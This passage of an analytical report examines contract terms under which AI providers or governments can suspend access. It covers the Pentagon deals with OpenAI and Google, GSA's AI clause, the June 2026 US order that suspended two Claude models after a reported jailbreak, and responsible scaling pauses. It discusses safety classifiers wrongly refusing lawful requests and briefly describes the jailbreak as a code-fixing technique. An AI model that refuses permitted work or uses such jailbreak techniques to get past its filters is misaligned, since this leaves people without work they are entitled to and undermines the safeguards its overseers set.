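The quoted ban on autonomous weapons is much narrower than the red line, because it applies only where a rule already requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. She also quoted the Department's directive, which requires only that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the Department decides that very little judgment is appropriate, the clause may forbid almost nothing.

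OpenAI's stronger argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on or near the weapon, and the agreement covers only models in the cloud. This is persuasive for a drone that has to work out of contact, but less so for a weapon with a steady data link, which could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change to those rules could not loosen the limits. None of the passages it quotes ties the limits to the current rules in this way. They give a date for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but the ban itself refers only to "Department policy". The unpublished text may settle this, but Tillipman complains that the public cannot check.

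### Blocking a request instead of suspending a customer

OpenAI's safety system, which it calls a "safety stack", includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. OpenAI can run and update these classifiers while the Department uses the model. This makes the agreement a provider-hosted deployment, unlike Anthropic's arrangement, in which the risk scores for each prompt stayed with the military.

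Unlike a suspension trigger, which cuts off the customer, a classifier can block a single request before the model answers. When it does, nobody has to weigh the account's revenue against the principle, and the Department is unlikely to retaliate over one refused prompt. The commitment problem is therefore much smaller, provided OpenAI leaves the classifiers on.

That proviso matters because "full discretion" lets OpenAI loosen the system as well as tighten it. Employees who fear that the company will give way under pressure have no published rule to hold it to, and neither do officers who fear a refusal during an operation. The only suspension power OpenAI mentions is the right to terminate, which it says it would have under "any contract". It has published no standard of proof, intermediate step, notice period or terms for restoring access.

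Tillipman thinks the Department accepted this structure because it removes the risk that a supplier will disable the model during an operation. The structure does remove OpenAI's claim to decide which lawful uses are acceptable, but OpenAI probably has more technical power to interrupt service than Anthropic ever had. The Department blacklisted Anthropic, which could not reach its model after delivery, and signed with OpenAI, which runs its own filters. This suggests that the Department objected mainly to a supplier claiming authority over the Department's decisions.

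### Remedies that arrive late

Tillipman first objects that termination comes after the misuse. It also withdraws the technology entirely, so it cannot correct one bad use while the contract continues. The American coup clause had the same defect. A company may also be unable to use its right to terminate. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

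Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government must usually keep performing the contract and claim compensation afterwards, which can take months or years. Many military AI deals appear to be "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the normal procurement rules, where the only dispute procedure is the one the parties wrote themselves. OpenAI has not said which kind it signed. If users reach the model through another contractor's platform, a separate commercial agreement may govern their use of it.

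OpenAI replied to earlier critics ten days before Tillipman's article was published. It does not expect the Department to break the contract, and it relies more on prevention than on remedies. OpenAI says its classifiers let it verify independently that nobody has crossed a red line, and that its cleared staff provide "additional assurance". Tillipman accepts that this kind of technical enforcement may be the most meaningful protection in the deal because it can act in time, but she doubts whether the Department will let it.

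### Who decides what is lawful

The new surveillance clause begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws" and bans only surveillance that the Department carries out "intentionally". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign company's contacts and the answer included profiles of several hundred Americans, the Department could say that it never intended to monitor them. Tillipman argues that compliance would then depend on how the Department describes the task, not on what the system produced. Italy's parliamentary committee similarly focused on purpose when it accepted that the secret services had spied on two activists for reasons unconnected with their activism.

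She proposes that the contract either define domestic surveillance to include results the user could have foreseen or require a set procedure whenever information about Americans turns up.

The second sentence OpenAI added in March covers personal data that the Department buys. This closes a gap, since the Department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing information about American citizens, according to Warren's letter. But the sentence prohibits only "deliberate" tracking, so the question of intent remains.

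Tillipman reads the opening words as tying the ban to laws that the Pentagon interprets and applies. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that it could enforce and that did not depend on the law. OpenAI's similar prohibition refers back to the law, so the Pentagon, as the customer, is the first and often the only interpreter. OpenAI replies that the Pentagon already regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal, and that the contract now makes this explicit. Tillipman answers that such an agreement lasts only as long as the government keeps its current interpretation of the law.

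A suspension trigger cannot work if the customer decides whether a breach has occurred. The provider could prove from its own logs that the model had profiled thousands of Americans, and the Department could accept those facts but still deny a breach because its lawyers considered the programme lawful.

### When the safety system refuses a lawful request

The contract lets the Department use the model for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI may block whatever its safety system rejects. Tillipman asks which of these prevails when they conflict, and no published term answers this.

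Such conflicts could be common. The Department says its staff have sent tens of millions of prompts to its AI tools in five months, perhaps about 200,000 a day. To illustrate with invented rates, if one prompt in 10,000 crossed a red line, and the classifiers caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the rest, they would stop 19 forbidden requests a day and about 200 lawful ones. Most of the 200 users would rephrase the request or give up, but the Department would have new examples every day of a supplier blocking lawful work.

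Each side could find support in the quoted wording. OpenAI might argue that its safety system is one of the "well-established safety and oversight protocols" that the Department's use is subject to. The Department might answer that those protocols are its own, and that the same sentence also refers to "operational requirements". Hegseth's January memorandum favours the Department because it calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably be read to include technical filters as well as contract terms.

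Altman's remarks to employees do not suggest he thinks OpenAI would win such an argument. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that account, the safety system stays in place because the Department wants OpenAI's models. An equally good rival with fewer filters would weaken the Department's reason to accept it. Altman predicted such a rival, naming xAI as the company likely to offer the government whatever it wanted.

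### What the other developers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, reached an agreement for classified systems a few days before OpenAI did. Google followed in late April. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", and news of it broke hours after more than 560 Google employees published a letter on the subject.

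The reported terms of Google's Pentagon deal give it less control than OpenAI says it has under its own agreement. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported the terms, and eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes them. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". It must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

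Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract appears to state this as a shared view, with no consequence if the Department departs from it. Google also could not rely on its filters to enforce this view, because it must adjust them on request.

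On 1 May the Department announced a larger group of suppliers for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, counts seven, including the three that had already signed. Warren's later letter lists eight, adding Oracle. Some, such as Amazon and Microsoft, mainly provide computing infrastructure. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model to the public.

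The Department has not published the terms. Warren asked whether they were identical for all eight companies, how they differed from xAI's February agreement, and whether the Department had offered any company terms it never offered Anthropic. The answers matter for judging the blacklist, because if the Department accepted OpenAI's filters but would not let Anthropic keep two sentences in a policy, it did not apply the same rule to both companies.

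Warren also cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. When several suppliers serve the same networks, one supplier's threat to suspend service carries less weight, just as Israel's move to other cloud companies reduced the impact of Microsoft's cut-off. The Department says it wants several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one, which is a sensible aim for any large buyer but also weakens such threats.

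### The same standard for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the federal government uses to buy goods and services. In March 2026 it proposed a clause for AI purchases that would have extended the "any lawful use" standard well beyond the military. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The system could not have refused a request on the basis of the provider's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial agreement, including the terms of a developer that sold through a reseller.

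Under this draft, a provider could have written a suspension trigger into its usage policy but could not have relied on it against an agency whose use was lawful. Violations would also have been hard to detect, because provider staff could look at government data only where strictly necessary to supply the system or respond to an incident, and had to record each access in a log that the government could see. The draft did not require companies to retrain their models, so the models might have kept the refusals they learned in training, but a separate filter like the one OpenAI runs for the Pentagon would have been much harder to defend.

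The suspension power in the draft belonged to the customer. The government could stop using a system until the provider fixed "performance issues", and could charge the provider for removing the system if the provider failed to follow "unbiased AI principles".

Industry objected, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of the particular contract, and only the model's commercially available features. The earlier licence had contained the ban on refusals. A provider whose ordinary product declines certain requests could therefore argue that the government was buying the product with those limits.

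The June version also gave suppliers more protection. An agency could charge a supplier removal costs only after it had given written notice of the specific failure, disclosed enough information for the supplier to understand the complaint, and ended the contract because the supplier had not fixed the failure. Government customers could reasonably ask for the same treatment when a provider threatens to suspend them. Anthropic promises much less in its standard terms, which require only reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension.

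GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, an official departure from its regulations that applies before formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time" without identifying a performance problem. If the government terminates for cause, the supplier's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the order concerned.

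The final clause keeps one part of the March approach: it overrides conflicting provider policies and terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The narrower licence should mean fewer conflicts, but a provider that wants the right to suspend an agency would probably be safer negotiating it into the contract than leaving it in a policy on its website.

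Some of the government's own conditions are vague. For example, it may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose content they dislike, according to *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The same article quotes Tillipman, who was relieved that GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles".

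Despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, GSA expanded its agreement with the company on 27 October, giving agencies a 40% discount on usage (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

### Congress

Tillipman's main conclusion is that contracts are the wrong place to settle these questions. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can rewrite it in private or, as OpenAI and the Department did within days, in public under pressure.

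Congress has been addressing military AI in the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, says the drafts cover autonomous weapons policy and AI procurement, among other subjects. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a member of the committee, voted against the bill over the cost of the war in Iran, but her office describes the Senate provisions as the "first-ever guardrails" on the Department's use of AI. A week later the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails.

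Rules on what the Department may do differ from rules that let a supplier keep its own restrictions, but they would affect every "any lawful use" contract at once because they would change what is lawful. A provider could then cite a statute instead of its own policy when refusing a use, which would give the Department less reason to see the refusal as a company interfering in military decisions.

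The wording would matter as much as it does in a contract. A duty to keep "appropriate" human judgment lets the Pentagon decide what "appropriate" means. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" because, it argues, an operator with less time to think can only approve whatever the machine proposes. Five seconds may be too short for a good decision, but an inspector could check the log to see whether the operator had that long.

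## The June 2026 US order to suspend two Claude models, and promises of continuity abroad

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models from all foreigners, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone that evening. The order did not depend on anything the customers had done. Pentagon officials had previously feared that Anthropic itself would withdraw Claude at a bad moment.

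Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

### One Friday in June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way past the filters, for Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

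*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives the two sides' differing accounts of the next day. A source close to Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to act. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

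The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics.

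Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. LBC reported that the company asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models kept working.

Microsoft had also cut off more than the law clearly required when it suspended Nayara Energy, but Anthropic had less choice because Lutnick had named the company and both models and threatened prosecution. Even so, the letter might have allowed an American agency to keep its service if it could prove the citizenship of every user. Anthropic's standard contract requires customers to help verify their identity but has no procedure for certifying the nationality of their staff. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that Anthropic could have avoided a total shutdown if it and its customers could have shown that they were excluding foreigners.

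### A private letter and a new legal theory

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in listed countries.

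Neither power fits the order easily. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. Commerce had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

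Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy much of a model's ability through distillation, as Anthropic has warned. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not restrict showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, and no court settled the matter. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that the company told the court each day without the model reduced its chance of survival.

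### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's importance but not its existence, describing it as a narrow technique of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic said that recalling products over such findings would stop all new releases if the standard applied to every developer, because none can make a model that resists every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

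Anthropic later tested its argument, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert with whom it had shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

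Officials judged the risk by what the model could do if its filters failed more seriously. One told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level. On that view, it matters little that a weaker model could repeat one demonstration. The government may also have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had approved, and that the National Security Agency was urging emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. One of the added organisations was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

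Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested its original and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether its experts disagreed with Lutnick or were answering a different question.

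### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria would lead him to lift the order and who would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order. A customer facing suspension would want answers to the same questions.

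On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The government had earlier approved 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them overseas, but the foreign ones had to wait for their access to be restored.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, nineteen days after it shut them off. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

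Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers everywhere got back a slightly more restrictive product. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

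The government can therefore still suspend Anthropic's models at its discretion, and its condition for doing so, "should circumstances change", is vaguer than anything in the company's own terms. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary scheme for showing it new models before release.

### Who pays for the lost days

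Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic, whose terms left Legion few grounds for a suit. Anthropic disclaims liability for suspensions and can terminate a contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. For other claims, it excludes lost profits and the cost of a substitute, and caps damages at the customer's last twelve months of fees. A customer with only American staff might argue that the law never prohibited serving it. Anthropic could answer that its belief was reasonable because it had no way to tell which customers had only American staff.

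Cloud contracts offer limited compensation even for ordinary failures. Customers usually get a service credit, a discount on the bill for any month in which the service was available less than the provider promised. Microsoft (2025) defines the credit as a percentage of the fees for the affected service and excludes previews, the trial versions in which cloud companies often introduce new models. Microsoft can also end a preview at any time without notice.

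Most service agreements also exclude downtime caused by law or government order, according to Terms.Law, a commentary by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov. A provider may also rely on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing when events beyond its control prevent it. Tokmakov points out that many such clauses list wars and earthquakes but not regulatory action, so the two sides may discover during the shutdown that they read the contract differently.

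Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital group pays $100,000 a month for a model and spends an extra $600,000 on staff when the model is unavailable for nineteen days. A 25% service credit would return $25,000, but the group would get nothing if the contract excluded government orders. Tokmakov suggests that customers should get no credits for such an interruption, but should eventually be able to stop paying and leave the contract. Even if the fees stopped on the first day, the group would save only about $63,000, roughly a tenth of its loss.

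A right to switch models is more useful to a customer than a refund. Tokmakov advises customers to define the service by what it does, such as summarising records, rather than by model name, so that the provider has to supply a comparable replacement. He says businesses whose contracts let them change models kept working in June. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, recommends spreading work across several models and knowing which employees are American, in case a future order exempts Americans.

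Forrester thought the order did modest damage to large companies, because few had built anything important on a three-day-old model. An order suspending a model that a tax office had used for two years would be far more disruptive.

### Microsoft's promise to European governments

European governments had worried about such an order for more than a year. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft's Brad Smith promised that the company would use every legal means, including going to court, to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft said it would write this promise, called the European Digital Resilience Commitment, into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and make it binding on the parent company and its subsidiaries.

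As Microsoft described it, the term requires the company to contest an order but doesn't guarantee that service will continue. A government could sue if Microsoft complied without contesting the order. If Microsoft contested it and lost, the company would have kept its promise, but the government would still lose its email. A company also normally has to obey an order while contesting it, unless a judge suspends the order. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and the affair ended before there was a ruling in Legion's case.

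The 2018 Act also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the statute courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it reasoned badly.

Microsoft has a record of challenging the US government in court. In 2013 it refused to hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach them. Congress undid that victory in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data they control wherever they keep it, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

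### The prosecutor's mailbox

Two weeks after Smith's promise, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The United States had imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025 because of the court's arrest warrants against Israeli leaders.

Microsoft said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout a process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if only the official lost his account. Neither establishes whether Microsoft demanded the disconnection or the court chose it to protect everyone else's access. Most European politicians who cited the case as proof of an American "kill switch" assumed that Microsoft had demanded it.

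Smith's promise might not have helped Khan anyway, because the court is neither a national government nor the European Commission, and sanctions on one person are not an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe. According to the *New York Times*, Microsoft later said it had changed its policies and had left the accounts of four judges working when Washington sanctioned them in June 2025, which suggests it had some discretion all along. Even so, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state.

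### Offers that go further

Several American companies now offer European customers arrangements that go beyond a promise to sue, and these differ in who could keep the service running after an order.

| Arrangement | Who keeps it running | What an American order could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's promise to contest orders | Microsoft | The whole service, if the court challenge fails |
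| Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland | European partners, with a legal right to use the code | Updates and support, and perhaps release of the code |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, opened in January 2026 | EU-resident staff of German subsidiaries, with access to a copy of the code | Updates and new equipment, and support from the American parent |
| Bleu and S3NS in France, Delos in Germany | Local companies using Microsoft or Google technology | Updates and new licences |

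Local ownership offers the strongest protection, because Washington would have to act against a French or German company that is not part of an American group. But a cloud system cannot run safely for long without security fixes, so local ownership might give a government months to move rather than an evening.

They would help users of a frontier AI model less. Backup code would be little use without the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay says handing weights to a foreigner probably does count as releasing technology. The June order covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so releasing a stored copy in Switzerland to a French partner could require a licence.

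A ministry that took the weights before any dispute, as the Pentagon did with Claude, could go on using the model after an order, although it might face penalties of its own. But customer hosting, which best protects a customer from the provider's home state, also prevents the provider from using its own suspension trigger.

### A limit the provider cannot write away

An American company could promise a European government that service will never stop, as Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel, but it could not lawfully keep that promise against a valid US order to suspend service. Its managers would almost certainly obey the order rather than risk prosecution, even if the customer could then claim damages. A court might well excuse the company from paying them.

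Buyers who switched to a non-US provider would face a similar risk from another government. Forrester warns that a European or Chinese model is also exposed to export controls and to its own government's decisions. A state that uses a domestic provider avoids foreign orders, but few states have one that can compete with the best models.

A provider can reduce the risk of its own errors by publishing its evidence standard and accepting liability for mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry that keeps every rule faces a 3% chance each year of losing access through the provider's error and a 4% chance of losing it through an order from the provider's home state, for a combined chance of nearly 7%. Even a perfect contract would remove only the first risk, leaving the ministry with a 4% chance of an undeserved suspension each year.

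That remaining risk also makes suspension a weaker deterrent to misuse, because it gives customers a reason to prepare a backup. In the earlier example, the interior ministry held back because its expected loss of 60 million exceeded its gain of 50 million from misuse. If it had followed Hengesbaugh's sensible advice and prepared a second model, suspension might cost it only 250 million instead of 400 million. Its expected loss would then fall to 0.3 × 0.5 × 250 = 37.5 million, less than its gain from misuse. The powers of the provider's home state therefore limit how confident a foreign customer can be that the provider's triggers will fire when they should and that access will otherwise continue.

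## Responsible scaling policies as commitments to pause

AI developers have also written triggers that apply to themselves. A responsible scaling policy lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. The developer promises to stop training a model or withhold it from users if it reaches one of these capabilities before the safeguards are ready. In 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first of these policies, withdrew its promise to pause, while OpenAI paused training twice.

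### The if-then form

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

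A commitment to pause has one advantage over most of the customer triggers described so far, because it includes a condition for resuming work, which is that the safeguards are good enough. Cellebrite and Microsoft never published such terms. But OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

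Anthropic argued in 2023 that a promise to pause would give it a reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would allow it to build the next model. The promise creates that incentive only if the company expects to keep it. The public, whom the promise protects, has no contract to enforce, so a developer that breaks the promise loses little beyond its reputation.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

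Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter protections at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's board had to approve any amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the directors.

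Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy, but it acted on one of the thresholds. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people build biological or chemical weapons. Eight days earlier it had amended the policy so that the third level's security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The change is defensible because few companies could stop a determined spy on their own staff, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard, and outsiders had no way to object.

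The larger change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it had dropped its promise to slow or stop the training and release of new models whose abilities outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The company itself commits to a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. According to *TIME*, Anthropic will delay development if its leaders think both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

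Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its pledge. It had hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, and this had not happened. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote that the new system replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, instead of tying the company to the mast. The allusion is to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Philosophers and economists often use this story to illustrate binding commitments, so the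 board member was rejecting the idea of binding the company in advance, as well as this particular threshold.

The argument about weak rivals has some force, because a careful company that stops for a year does little for safety if a careless one a month behind takes the lead. It has less force the further ahead the careful company is, and the new policy seems to allow for that. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway, hoping that others would follow or that governments would require them to. That hope failed. Kydland and Prescott's government is in a similar position once people have built on the flood plain. Abandoning the rule may well be the best choice by then, which is why the rule was hard to believe.

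### The critics

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no AI company's safety promises deserve any trust.

Critics repeated the charge in November, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors while it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and the organisers cite the February change as one of their reasons.

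Anthropic announced the February amendment in a blog post that gave its reasons, and newspapers covered it at once, so "quietly" is an unfair description of that change. The word better describes the later amendments. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between 2 April and 26 May 2026, each with a marked-up copy, but few people will have compared them line by line.

The signatures are hard to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that they include Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a leading advocate of faster AI development. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI also signed. Both agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved, but they are unlikely to agree on whether it should have kept its promise to pause.

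Investors do not seem to have minded much that the promise was no longer in force. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if the promise had still applied, and buyers might have paid less for a company that could be obliged to stop work.

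Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day that Anthropic published version 3.0, which gave up its commitment to pause. Three days later Anthropic let the deadline pass and kept its two restrictions on military use, although it expected this to cost billions of dollars. The restrictions lost it no business from customers who had no wish to break them, while a pause would have put it further behind rivals every month. To keep the restrictions, Anthropic also only had to refuse, and employees and the public could see the refusal. A ministry should therefore be careful about inferring from either episode whether Anthropic would suspend its access.

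### Clauses about rivals

Before 2026, a footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. Google describes some safeguards as recommendations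 to the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

OpenAI's version is the easiest to check, because outsiders would at least see the announcement and could compare the two companies' safeguards. Under Google's wording, it would be difficult to tell when the company had departed from its policy.

None of these exceptions appears in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including these three, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Anthropic's new policy is in tension with that commitment. The company could correctly reply that the Seoul text lets each signatory set its own thresholds, but this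 is also why the text does little to restrain any of them.

A clause about rivals protects a developer from being the only one to stop, but doesn't give it a reason to stop when the others do. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers are evenly matched. Each one that pauses reduces the danger by an amount worth 40 to each developer. If only one pauses, the other takes business worth 100 from it. If both pause, each loses 20 from the delay.

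| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 40 + 40 − 20 = 60 | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| Continue | 40 + 100 = 140 | 0 |

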